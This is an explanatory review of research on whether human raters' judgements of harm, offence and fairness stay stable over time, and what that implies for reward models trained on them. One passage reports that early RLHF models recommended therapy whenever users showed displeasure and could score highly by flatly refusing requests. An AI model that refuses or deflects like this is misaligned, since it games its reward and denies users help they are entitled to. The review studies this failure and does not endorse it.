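# How stable are human judgements of fairness and harm, and what follows for AI models trained on them?

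## What are raters asked about fairness and harm, and how do their answers train a model?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start out as programs that predict the next piece of text. To turn one into an assistant that refuses harmful requests, such as help with a burglary, developers pay people to read model outputs and judge which of two answers is better, whether an answer is harmful, and sometimes whether it treats a group of people unfairly. These people are called raters, or "annotators" in many papers. Researchers call training on their judgements preference-based training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use some judgements only to test the finished model.

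This process assumes, though developers rarely say so, that the rater already has a standard of harm or fairness and that the task only measures it. If so, the same rater should give the same answer next week. Economists have studied for decades whether people's preferences work this way.

### One judgement, from the screen to the model

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published an unusually full account of the process in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The paper is old by the standards of the field but still useful. Anthropic hired online workers to chat with a model. For the harm data, the workers had to provoke it, a practice known as red-teaming, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery or trying to draw out abusive language. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and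 picked the more harmful one.

Suppose a worker asks how to read a partner's private messages. Response A declines and suggests talking to the partner, while response B lists spying apps. The worker picks B as the more harmful, and the dataset gains one row recording that A is better than B for this prompt. The core dataset held about 42,000 such harm comparisons and about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons.

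The researchers didn't define "harmful" for the workers and largely let them rely on their own intuitions. Workers could mark how strong their preferences were, but the researchers used those ratings only to drop the weakest preferences. The remaining comparisons all counted equally, so a firm judgement about a bank robbery had the same weight as a moderate preference between two rude remarks.

The next step is to train a reward model (Bai and colleagues say "preference model"), which takes a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

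P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of responses A and B, exp is the exponential function, and P is the predicted probability that a rater prefers A. In harm data, preferring A means finding it the less harmful of the two. If rA = 1.5 and rB = 0.5, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and P is 1/1.37, or 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. P depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

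Training uses the formula in reverse, adjusting the unknown scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater preferred A and 1.31 if the rater preferred B. Choosing B, the less expected option, also pushes the two scores almost three times as hard (0.73 against 0.27). The push is the same whether the rater had a good reason for the choice or misread the screen.

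In the last step, the model in training responds to many prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. No person reads these responses. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their dataset and another 369,000 that a language model had written. They subtracted a penalty from the scores for moving away from the starting model, but set it so low that they suspected it was unnecessary.

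The wording of the question put to raters can strongly affect how a trained model behaves. At an earlier stage of the project, many of the trained models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers traced this partly to the instruction to pick the more harmful of two responses. Those choices teach a model what to avoid but very little about how to answer a nasty request well, and the model can easily score highly by flatly refusing. The opposite instruction also caused problems, because workers who had to provoke harm and then choose the *least* harmful response sometimes got confused and introduced errors into the data.

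### The forms the question takes

The simplest alternative to having raters choose between two responses is to ask them for a yes/no label on harm. In *DisaBench* (2026), which tests the output of language models for harms to disabled people, raters marked each response as harmful or safe. A single label can cover several questions. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) instructs an AI judge, in terms much like a rater's briefing, to consider whether a response is "offensive or discriminatory", whether it aids a dangerous or illegal act, and whether it gives sensitive advice "without modesty or care", and then to reply YES or NO. Discrimination is a matter of fairness, so this harm label includes a fairness judgement that nobody can separate out afterwards.

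A rating scale keeps more detail. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated all 150 prompts in a test set on a scale from 0 to 100. The example given for 0 was a question about today's weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a question about trafficking children across borders. Raters placed each prompt between these ends by their own values. They judged users' requests and not the model's replies, which is a somewhat different task from the one in Anthropic's pipeline.

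Raters judge fairness separately from harm when they decide who should receive something scarce. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) showed people two hypothetical kidney patients and asked which should have priority for the only available kidney. Because one patient must go without, raters have to judge whose claim is stronger. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had used nearly the same question. The 2025 study described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, life years to be gained, number of dependent children, and past violent crimes.

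Keswani and colleagues also used the Bradley-Terry model, scoring each patient as a weighted sum of the features. If a rater's weight on waiting time is 0.2 per year, and patient A has waited five years longer than an otherwise identical patient B, A's score is higher by 1 and the model again predicts that the rater will choose A with probability 0.73.

The form of the question also determines what information the data contain. A choice between two responses doesn't record how harmful the rater finds either one, so a rater who finds both harmless and a rater who finds both appalling can produce the same data. That may be an advantage, because people seem to agree more readily on what is worse than on how bad it is. The four raters in *DisaBench* had median harm ratings of prompts ranging from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.99).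 However, this evidence comes from only four people ranking broad categories, and two responses to the same prompt can be much harder to rank.

In all of these tasks the rater has nothing riding on the answer, which makes it what economists call a stated preference.

### Disagreeing with others and disagreeing with oneself

The Bradley-Terry model allows for inconsistent judgements, since it predicts that A will win with probability 0.73 rather than with certainty. But its scores are fixed, so rA doesn't depend on who is judging or on which day. If 100 raters compare A and B, and A wins 73 times, perhaps 73 of them would always prefer A and the other 27 would always prefer B, or perhaps each of the 100 would pick A about 73% of the time. The reward model learns the same scores in both cases.

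Telling these two cases apart takes two measurements. *Between-rater agreement* is how often different raters give the same judgement of the same item. *Within-rater agreement* is how often a rater agrees with their own earlier judgement of it. A judgement is stable when within-rater agreement is high. Within-rater agreement would be 100% in the first case above and about 61% (0.73² + 0.27²) in the second.

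Researchers almost always report between-rater agreement only. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported within-rater agreement. They argue that the field, by leaving it out, in effect assumes it is 100%. They also ran a small experiment with 16 raters, using items on which earlier raters had disagreed. Those who labelled texts as offensive or not gave the same label two weeks later 74.4% of the time, only a little more often than two different raters agreed with each other (68.3%).

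Abercrombie and colleagues tested whether between-rater and within-rater agreement together reveal the cause of disagreement, and found that they did not. Their hypothesis was that low between-rater and high within-rater agreement should indicate real differences of opinion, while low agreement on both should indicate ambiguous items or poor work. To test this, they had researchers sort the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. The sorting did not explain the agreement rates, and the researchers hardly agreed on it among themselves.

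### Cohen's kappa

Raw percentages flatter the raters, because some agreement comes from luck. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, a tutorial by Google data scientists, has a nice example: two people who never look at the item, and who each say "yes" only when a die lands on six, will agree 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

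Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance would give, considering how often each label occurs. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would give. The formula works for two raters, and equally for one rater on two occasions. Suppose a rater labels 100 responses in March and the same 100 in April:

| | April: harmful | April: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
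| **March: harmful** | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| **March: safe** | 8 | 62 | 70 |
| **Total** | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The rater repeats the label for 18 + 62 = 80 of the 100 responses, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.80. By chance, both labels would be "harmful" with probability 0.30 × 0.26 = 0.078 and both "safe" with probability 0.70 × 0.74 = 0.518, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.596. Kappa is then 0.204/0.404, or about 0.50, which means the agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect.

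The gap between raw agreement and kappa widens when harms are rare. If a rater marks ten of 100 responses as harmful in March and ten different ones in April, 80 of the labels still match, but kappa is −0.11. *DisaBench* shows the effect in real harm data. The two raters of each response agreed on about 73% of the responses, and the average kappa was 0.31. A fifth rater then settled the 143 disputed cases. The rate of harmful responses was 17.5% among those the two raters had agreed on and 23.6% overall, so the overall rate depends a good deal on one person's judgement of the hardest cases.

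When a rater labels the same items twice, kappa assumes that the two sets of labels are independent. A rater who remembers their earlier answers will therefore look more consistent than they are.

### Steady and wrong

A rater can have a high kappa with themselves and still judge badly. Unofficial Google Data Science compares a rater to a bathroom scale. A scale that reads five pounds too high every morning is consistent but wrong. In the test by Li and colleagues, raters were badly split on some prompts, including one that asks which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. A rater who marks anything that mentions self-harm as dangerous will give the same answer to that prompt every time, whether or not it is right.

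If a rater calls the same response harmful in March and safe in April, and the right answer has not changed, at least one of the labels is wrong. Unstable judgements therefore limit how accurate the labels can be, but a rater who gives the same answer both times can still be wrong.

Measuring raters' accuracy requires a set of correct answers, and for harm it is unclear who could supply them. Bai and colleagues compared their workers' choices with those of Anthropic's own researchers and found about 63% agreement, which they called poor. If chance agreement is 50%, that is a kappa of about 0.26. But the disagreement shows that the workers were mistaken only if the researchers were right. Stability can be measured without first settling what harm is.

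### What people still judge in 2026

Early on, developers began to move harm judgements from human raters to AI models. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers kept human comparisons for helpfulness but had an AI model judge harm using written principles. The company's current models go through a training stage meant to teach them the values in a long document, Claude's constitution.

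People are still involved in the process, though. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company uses crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could mean human or machine preferences. The practice looks settled, because thezvi saw no meaningful differences from earlier cards in the training section of a later Anthropic model's system card, as reported in the commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

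OpenAI is also moving towards machine supervision. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company described GPT-6 Astra as its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists both synthetic data and human-generated text, but this description is too broad to show who judged what.

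None of these statements includes a number, so an outsider can't really estimate how much human harm judgements influence a 2026 model. They clearly have some influence. At Anthropic, crowd workers still select preferences and also help to evaluate safety, so an unstable judgement could distort a model's safety evaluation even where an AI judge had supplied the training labels.

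## Do raters label the same content as harmful when asked again?

Raters often label the same content differently when asked again. In the two experiments that test this most directly, online workers labelled whether texts were hateful or offensive, then changed about a quarter of their labels when they repeated the task at least two weeks later. Closely supervised experts were far more consistent on a similar task, so the rate of change seems to depend on who the raters are and the conditions they work under.

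### Hate speech after two to eight weeks

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, recruited 30 native German speakers with fluent English through Prolific, a platform for online studies. The raters marked 96 texts, half in each language, as hateful or not. Many of the texts concerned political controversies. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions short, giving only a definition (language that threatens or demeans people, openly or by implication, because of something like their gender or ethnicity) and one example of each kind.

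The raters labelled the same texts again two to eight weeks later. Each round also contained four clear examples of hate speech as attention checks. Of the 28 people who finished both rounds, 22 got every check right. The main results cover only those 22, although the figures for the whole group were similar.

These raters gave the same label both times for 74.5% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.49. If all the texts were equally hard to label, this would correspond to a flip rate of about 15%. The flip rate is the probability that a recorded label differs from the one the rater would usually give that text.

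Individual raters repeated between 20.0% and 91.6% of their labels. A rater who guessed would repeat about 50%, so the rater at 20.0% must have judged the two rounds in systematically different ways, perhaps by marking nearly everything as hateful in one round and very little in the other. The attention checks could easily miss this, because all the check texts were hateful and a rater who always answered "hateful" would pass. Without this one rater, the average would be about 77%.

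Two different raters gave the same label 64.2% of the time, so they disagreed about 36% of the time. A single rater disagreed with their own earlier label about 26% of the time, only ten points less. A developer who attributed all of that 36% to differences in values would greatly overstate those differences.

The majority label was much more stable, with 88.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.77, though it still changed for about 11 of the 96 texts. Individual changes partly cancel out in a group. If 18 of 22 people call a text hateful, at least eight of them have to change their answers before the majority reverses, and more if anyone switches the other way. In the process that Bai and colleagues described at Anthropic, each comparison records only one worker's choice, so there is no majority label to reduce the effect of individual changes.

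The texts also came with older labels from two people who had agreed almost perfectly, according to the collection's creators. The majority vote of the 22 new raters matched those labels only 71.7% of the time. Two raters can evidently share an understanding of "hateful" that many other people don't have.

### The same texts in another language

In the second round, half of the texts appeared in the other language. Abercrombie and colleagues expected this to make the labels less stable because of the foreign-language effect. People sometimes take a different position on a moral dilemma when they read it in their second language, and bilingual people tend to feel swearwords less strongly in that language. A German speaker might find an insult hateful in German but only rude in English.

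Raters were instead more consistent when the language changed, repeating 76.9% of their labels, compared with 72.3% when it stayed the same. The direction of the switch made little difference (77.2% from English to German and 76.6% from German to English). But 8 of the 22 raters were more consistent when the language stayed the same, and the researchers suspect that 96 texts are too few to separate the effect of language from other influences on the labels. The foreign-language effect may still exist for harm labels, but if so, it was too small to detect in a study where about a quarter of the labels changed anyway.

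The result also suggests that recognising the exact words of a text didn't help raters much after two weeks. If they had recognised the wording and repeated their earlier labels, they should have been more consistent when the language stayed the same, but on average they weren't. They may still have remembered the gist of a text across languages.

### Harm labels beside other kinds of label

*Consistency is Key* reports almost the same figure. Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 raters do four tasks with 50 items each, then repeat them after two weeks. Across all four tasks, the raters gave the same answer 74.2% of the time. They judged whether a text was offensive, whether a text was positive, negative or objective (sentiment), whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it (entailment), and whether an expression referred to something (anaphora).

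The researchers also sorted the items by whether raters agreed with each other and with their own earlier labels. Items are clear if raters agree in both ways, subjective if raters disagree only with each other, and ambiguous if they also disagree with themselves. The remaining combination, in which raters agree with each other but not with themselves, should be rare. It could come from systematic errors or from a whole population changing its values between the two rounds.

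| Task | Different raters agree | Same rater agrees | Clear | Subjective | Ambiguous | Agree with each other, not with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | 68.3% | 74.4% | 38% | 18% | 30% | 14% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 38% | 10% | 46% | 6% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 28% | 20% | 48% | 4% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 56% | 10% | 22% | 12% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 40% | 14.5% | 36.5% | 9% |

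Offence labels were about as stable as the average for the four tasks. They were less stable than anaphora labels but slightly more stable than entailment labels, even though most people would call entailment a question of logic and language. This makes it hard to attribute the instability of harm labels to anything specific to moral judgement. Difficult texts and tired raters would make labels less stable in all four tasks.

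Of the offence texts on which raters disagreed with each other, five in eight were texts on which individual raters also changed their own labels when asked again. Less often, raters disagreed with each other but each kept to their own label. Similarly, in the hate-speech study, texts that divided the group tended to get inconsistent labels from individual raters, with a correlation of 0.62.

There are good reasons not to use the sorting on individual items, though. The attempt to validate it failed, as the previous section described, and the shares depend on where the researchers draw the line between high and low agreement. In addition, the last column shows that raters agreed more with each other than with themselves on 14% of the offence texts, which can't happen on average if raters waver at random on a text. Some of these texts are probably in that column because 16 raters give only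 a rough measurement of any single text.

Raters in the two studies repeated almost the same share of their labels, 74.4% for offence and 74.5% for hate speech, but the kappas were 0.27 and 0.49. A more lopsided mix of labels in the offence task probably explains much of the gap.

Few published studies can be compared with these results. Abercrombie and colleagues' review, based on searches in September 2022, found 56 papers, of which more than half dealt with machine translation and only one with abusive language. Most of the papers that stated or implied a time gap had raters repeat items in the same session, when they could easily remember their answers. Another 15 papers gave too little information to work out the gap.

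### Experts, supervision and practice

*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021), the one paper on abusive language, reports by far the highest consistency. Raters judged whether people were being abusive in conversations with chatbots, then relabelled 10% of the data. On whether a remark was abusive at all, the kappa between a rater's first and second labels was 0.89. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that these raters were experts who worked under closer supervision than the online workers in their own study.

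Expertise and supervision could plausibly explain the difference, but no experiment has isolated them here. The material also differed, and an insult aimed at a chatbot may be easier to recognise than hatred in a comment about politics. The experts were less consistent about how severe the abuse was and whether it was direct. This matters for harm ratings on a scale, because a rater can be sure that a remark is abusive but unsure how bad it is.

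In a newer Polish study of manipulation, *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people read AI-written texts in which someone tries to influence a teenager. They identified which of 20 techniques the person used, such as flattery or guilt, and described the possible consequences of giving in. Each rater labelled 30 texts, spent two weeks on about 175 others, and then labelled the first 30 again from scratch.

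The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa and here counted overlapping sets of techniques as partial agreement. Alpha was 0.442 between the same rater's first and repeat answers, and 0.319 between different raters. Psychologists and communication experts were more consistent with their own earlier answers than teachers, parents and adolescents were (0.514 versus 0.394). These figures aren't directly comparable with 0.89, because a choice among 20 techniques leaves more room for change than a yes/no label. They do suggest that expertise helps but doesn't guarantee stable answers on a harder task.

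The raters assigned almost the same number of technique labels in both rounds, 1,821 in the first and 1,816 in the second, but on average only 65% of the original labels remained. Comparing only the totals would therefore miss most of the change.

Some of the change looks like learning. The experts listed an average of 2.28 possible consequences per text in the first round and 3.27 in the second, so they noticed more ways a teenager might come to harm. Language models also did slightly better at detecting the techniques when the researchers gave them labels from the second round instead of the first, but the largest gain was only from 0.521 to 0.536 on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers had also held a question-and-answer session after the first round, which may have changed how raters understood the task.

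*IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) also asked raters to score how serious the consequences would be, which is close to a harm rating. Different raters agreed very little on these scores (kappa = 0.143). The paper does not report how well raters agreed with their own earlier scores, but the team released 749 pairs of first and repeated annotations from which others could calculate this agreement.

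### Choosing between two AI responses

All of these tasks collect labels, whereas most preference-based training uses comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of AI responses to questions they had earlier put to ChatGPT. Only one response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 51 times (68.0%).

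Strong preferences were more consistent than slight ones. Participants repeated 34 of 46 choices (73.9%) when they had first called one response "much better", and 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then kept only the strong preferences for their main experiments. This left 291 of the 673 comparisons in which a participant had preferred one response, so using the more consistent judgements meant discarding more than half of the data.

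The participants were choosing the answer they would rather receive, and harm was not a particular focus. The answers were to their own questions, which should have made the task easier for them than for a hired worker. But choosing between two decent answers to an everyday question can be harder than choosing between a refusal and a set of burglary instructions. The scale also had a middle option, "about the same", and moving to it counted as failing to repeat the choice. Some of the 32% who did not repeat their choice may therefore have lost a preference without reversing it.

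The same amount of wavering can look less serious on a rating scale than on a yes/no label. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two AI responses from one to five and later scored the same pairs in reverse order. The two sets of scores differed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. If raters gave whole numbers, as many as a third of the scores on one of the questions could have changed, by one point each. With a yes/no harm label, a similarly slight shift in a rater's view can turn "safe" into "harmful".

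None of these studies retests the judgement used in Anthropic's pipeline, where a worker picks the more harmful of two responses. The retests of hate and offence labels are closest in subject, and the three-day retest is closest in form.

### Few raters, short gaps and remembered answers

These percentages are imprecise because there were so few raters. The 74.5% for hate speech is an average across 22 people who differed widely, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 81%. For the choices between AI responses, the interval is about 57% to 78% if the 75 comparisons are treated as independent. It is probably wider, because only ten people made them all. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences is plausible, but it could be chance in a sample this small.

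Small retests can also miss a shift in a rater's threshold, especially when a label is rare. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two raters labelled rhetorical contrasts in research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels. On 80 hidden repeats, one rater gave the same label 67 times, and only two of the 13 changes involved "annoying". Yet this rater applied "annoying" to 5.6% of the 2026 items in a first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on another day. A shift of that size would change only three or four of 80 repeated labels. A shift towards stricter judgements of harm could be just as hard to detect.

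Memory pushes the figures up. Suppose a rater remembers a share *m* of their first answers and repeats them, and on the remaining items agrees with themselves at a rate *a*. The agreement that researchers observe is then:

observed agreement = m + (1 − m) × a

If the hate-speech raters remembered 10% of their answers, the observed 74.5% would mean a true rate of about 72%; if they remembered 20%, it would mean about 68%. Nobody measured how many answers raters remembered in these studies. The share was probably higher in the three-day retest, where each person had judged only a small number of pairs about their own questions. If they remembered 20%, the observed 68.0% in that retest would mean a true rate of 60%.

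Raters are less likely to repeat a label from memory when the gap between rounds is longer. Abercrombie and colleagues describe two earlier studies, one with gaps of a week to a month and another with gaps of minutes to days, in which raters became less consistent as the gap grew. In the hate-speech study, agreement didn't fall further between two and eight weeks, though there were few data points. A two-week gap may therefore be long enough for retesting such labels, and retests within a single session or a few days probably overstate raters' consistency.

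A very long gap creates a different problem, because raters may have changed their approach in the meantime. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, studied one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, then did it again months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but named the segments differently, using a similar sequence of labels that started one step apart. One expert and three myths can't establish a general rule, but they show that low agreement between a rater's two sets of labels doesn't have to mean the answers were random.

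The choice of people and texts also affects the results. Only 16 of the 30 people who began the four-task experiment finished it, and only 10 of the 87 participants in the study of AI responses appear in its retest. People who come back are probably more conscientious than those who don't, which would make raters in general look more consistent than they are. The choice of texts in the four-task experiment had the opposite effect, because the researchers picked items on which earlier raters had disagreed. The same 16 people would probably have repeated more of their labels on a more ordinary mix of texts with plenty of obvious cases.

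## Do judgements about fairness and moral trade-offs hold from one week to the next?

Most of these judgements hold from one week to the next, but a sizeable minority change. When psychologists gave people the same moral dilemmas a week apart, about one answer in seven switched from approving an act to rejecting it, or the reverse. In a two-week study of choices between kidney patients, people were almost perfectly consistent on easy cases, but on hard ones they departed from their own usual choice about 13% of the time. These tasks require more than labelling something as harmful, because people have to weigh one individual's interests against another's.

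### Six dilemmas, a week apart

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) tested 288 people, nearly all British, recruited through Prolific. The participants read six sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. They rated each act from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 for "Neither". Six to eight days later they rated the same acts again, with only the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise, so differences in wording can't explain the changes in the ratings.

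| Dilemma | Act in question | Correlation between sessions | Rating changed | Rating crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Make noise so that a shark attacks one swimmer instead of five | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Gas | Divert poisonous gas from five workers to one | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Footbridge | Push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway railway car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | Kill a patient in surgery to give five others his organs | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
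| Expedition | Cut a fellow hostage's throat so that the rest can escape | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | Smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find a hiding group | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Overall | | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

Most of the reversals were large. Ratings that crossed the midpoint moved by 3.56 points on average, more than half the length of the scale, so few of these people had merely moved from "slightly for" to "slightly against". Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint. In total, about a quarter of the verdicts changed between "should", "should not" and "neither". A similar share of hate-speech labels changed in the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, although the tasks and answer options were quite different.

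The reversals were spread over many people, so a developer could not remove most of them by dropping a few careless participants. Of the 288 participants, 46% reversed no verdicts, 33% reversed one, 16% reversed two and about 5% reversed three or more. These figures are close to the 40%, 40%, 16% and 4% expected if every participant had the same 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma. Only 5% of participants gave exactly the same six ratings both times.

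Such outlandish stories may not reveal much about ordinary moral judgement, because participants may not take them seriously and the dilemmas deliberately set one moral concern against another. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that their correlation was not unusual compared with those from several other moral questionnaires. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the other studies used different scales and longer gaps between tests.

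### Few of the changes came from reflection

Someone who changes a moral judgement after thinking about a dilemma for a week, or arguing about it with a friend, may have found a better answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore invited the participants back for a third session after another six to eight days, and 241 of them gave usable answers.

People who reversed their verdict on a dilemma between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing it between the second and third, compared with people who hadn't. A change made for a good reason should generally last, so this suggests that the reversals came mostly from people who kept wavering on a particular dilemma.

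The participants' own reports also suggest that reflection did not drive the changes in ratings. Nearly half said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study, and 16.2% of all participants said they had changed their minds as a result. This 16.2% accounted for 16.7% of the rating changes between the first two sessions and 18.8% of the reversals, so they changed their ratings hardly more than anyone else did. If reflection had driven the changes, we would expect their share to be larger. However, the researchers point out that people's reports about their own thinking are often inaccurate.

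The researchers also tested whether reflective people changed their judgements more. A questionnaire on open-minded thinking did not predict who would change. A scale for enjoyment of thinking and a set of trick maths problems were only weakly linked to reversals, in opposite directions, and answers on the enjoyment scale were not very consistent with one another. Some people may still have changed their minds for good reasons, but these results make it unlikely that most of the changes arose that way.

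Among ratings that changed in the second session but stayed on the same side of the midpoint, 45% moved towards the ends of the scale, which is about what chance would give. So people did not simply become surer of their views, which should have moved these ratings towards the ends.

Answers were somewhat steadier between the second and third sessions, with a correlation of 0.74 and 12% reversals. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) reports a correlation of 0.67 between the first two sessions for the same 241 people, so people dropping out can't explain the increase. Practice may have settled some of their views, and they may also have begun to remember their answers.

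### Why a respectable correlation can hide many reversals

The correlation of 0.66 between sessions for the dilemmas is just below the 0.70 that psychologists often treat as adequate. A correlation measures how well people keep their positions relative to one another, which they can do even while changing their verdicts.

Suppose four people rate an act 1, 2, 3 and 5, and a week later each rates it two points higher, at 3, 4, 5 and 7. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is 1, yet one person has gone from approving the act (3) to rejecting it (5), and another has gone from approving it (2) to being undecided (4).

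Random changes can also reverse many verdicts without lowering the correlation much. In a simple model, each rating is the person's usual view plus a random disturbance on the day. If both follow a bell curve, and the average view lies exactly on the midpoint, the expected share of reversals is:

share reversed = arccos(r) / π

Here r is the correlation between the two sessions, and arccos is the inverse cosine in radians. A correlation of 0.66 gives 27% reversals, and the conventional 0.70 gives 25%. Even 0.90, which most psychologists would call excellent, gives 14%.

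The dilemmas produced fewer reversals than the model predicts for 0.66, probably because opinion on some of them was heavily one-sided. Someone whose usual view is far from the midpoint can vary a lot without crossing it. This also helps explain why Transplant had a lower correlation than Baby (0.61 against 0.74) but fewer reversals (8% against 12%). If nearly everyone is firmly against killing the patient, people's answers differ little from one another, and a few large changes are enough to lower the correlation.

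An earlier study reached the same figure of 0.66 using a different method. *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues, 2017) tested the consistency of 122 adults. According to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, the participants gave yes/no verdicts on five dilemmas and repeated the task at least eight days later, and the researchers judged them "highly consistent".

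However, Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average answer across the dilemmas, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated the ratings of each dilemma separately and then averaged the correlations. If someone approves of diverting the gas but not of distracting the shark, and swaps those two ratings a week later, their average stays the same. The average shows whether a person generally favours saving the greater number, but the stability of each answer matters more for preference-based training, because a reward model learns from individual comparisons.

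### Fairness and harm over months and years

*Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011) introduced the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers harm and fairness separately. In half of the questionnaire, people agree or disagree with short moral statements, such as that it is morally wrong that rich children inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing.

Graham and colleagues retested 123 students after an average of 37 days and, as Rehren reports, found correlations of 0.71 for harm and 0.68 for fairness. A later retest of 137 American adults after a month found correlations of only 0.51 and 0.46, but these lower figures need some caution. For each of that study's 24 subscales, the retest correlation was within 0.04 of a measure of how closely answers to the subscale's questions were related in a single sitting. Stability over a month and consistency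 within one sitting are different properties and would rarely match so closely. The low correlations may partly reflect subscales that mix different kinds of questions.

Rehren avoided this problem by looking at individual answers. He reanalysed a public dataset from Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith, who had given the questionnaire to 127 people three times, with gaps of about two and a half years and one year.

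| Statements about | Gap | Correlation | Answer changed | Answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1 year | 0.81 | 34% | 10% |
| Harm | 2.5 years | 0.69 | 44% | 13% |
| Fairness | 1 year | 0.73 | 40% | 14% |
| Fairness | 2.5 years | 0.71 | 46% | 16% |

Answers about fairness reversed slightly more often than answers about harm, but with 127 people the difference could easily be due to chance. Answers reversed only a little more often over two and a half years than over one year, and about as often as answers to the dilemmas did over a single week. Steady drift in people's views should have produced far more reversals over the longer gap, so much of the instability is probably wavering that would already show up within weeks. The comparison with the dilemmas is rough, since agreeing with a general statement is a different task from judging a particular act.

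Real change does occur over several years, though. *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide* (Bollich, Hill and colleagues, 2016) analysed answers that male Harvard students gave in the 1960s, in their first year and again in their last. The questionnaire described 16 conflicts between helping a friend and following the rules, several of them about fairness to other people. In one, a student grading a test can mark a friend's paper leniently so that the friend passes.

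The two sets of decisions correlated at 0.53, even after the researchers used a statistical model to reduce noise from individual questions. By their last year, the students were also more willing on average to help the friend. Wavering in both directions would tend to cancel out, so this looks like a real shift in what the group thought was right. The shift took four years, so we can learn little from it about the reversals that occur within a week.

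### Who should get the kidney?

If someone's answer changes between two sessions, we can't tell which answer is their usual one. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* comes closer to finding out by asking the same questions many times. Participants had up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of kidney patients, and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions on the screen and shuffled the order of their features to make the repeats harder to spot.

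In the second, larger experiment, each repeated pair appeared twice per session, so a person could judge it up to 20 times. The researchers had designed three pairs to be easy and three to divide opinion. Participants were most evenly divided over one pair, choosing patient A 52.9% of the time. Patient A would gain 10 years of life and be able to work 20 hours a week after the transplant, supported one elderly dependent, had waited five years and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years and be able to work 40 hours a week, had no dependents, had waited three years and was obese.

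The researchers defined stability as the share of times a person made their more frequent choice. A person who chose A eight times out of ten would be 80% stable, and the lowest possible value is 50%. Average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% on the three easy pairs. On the three controversial pairs it was 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9%, so people made their less frequent choice 12% to 14% of the time on average.

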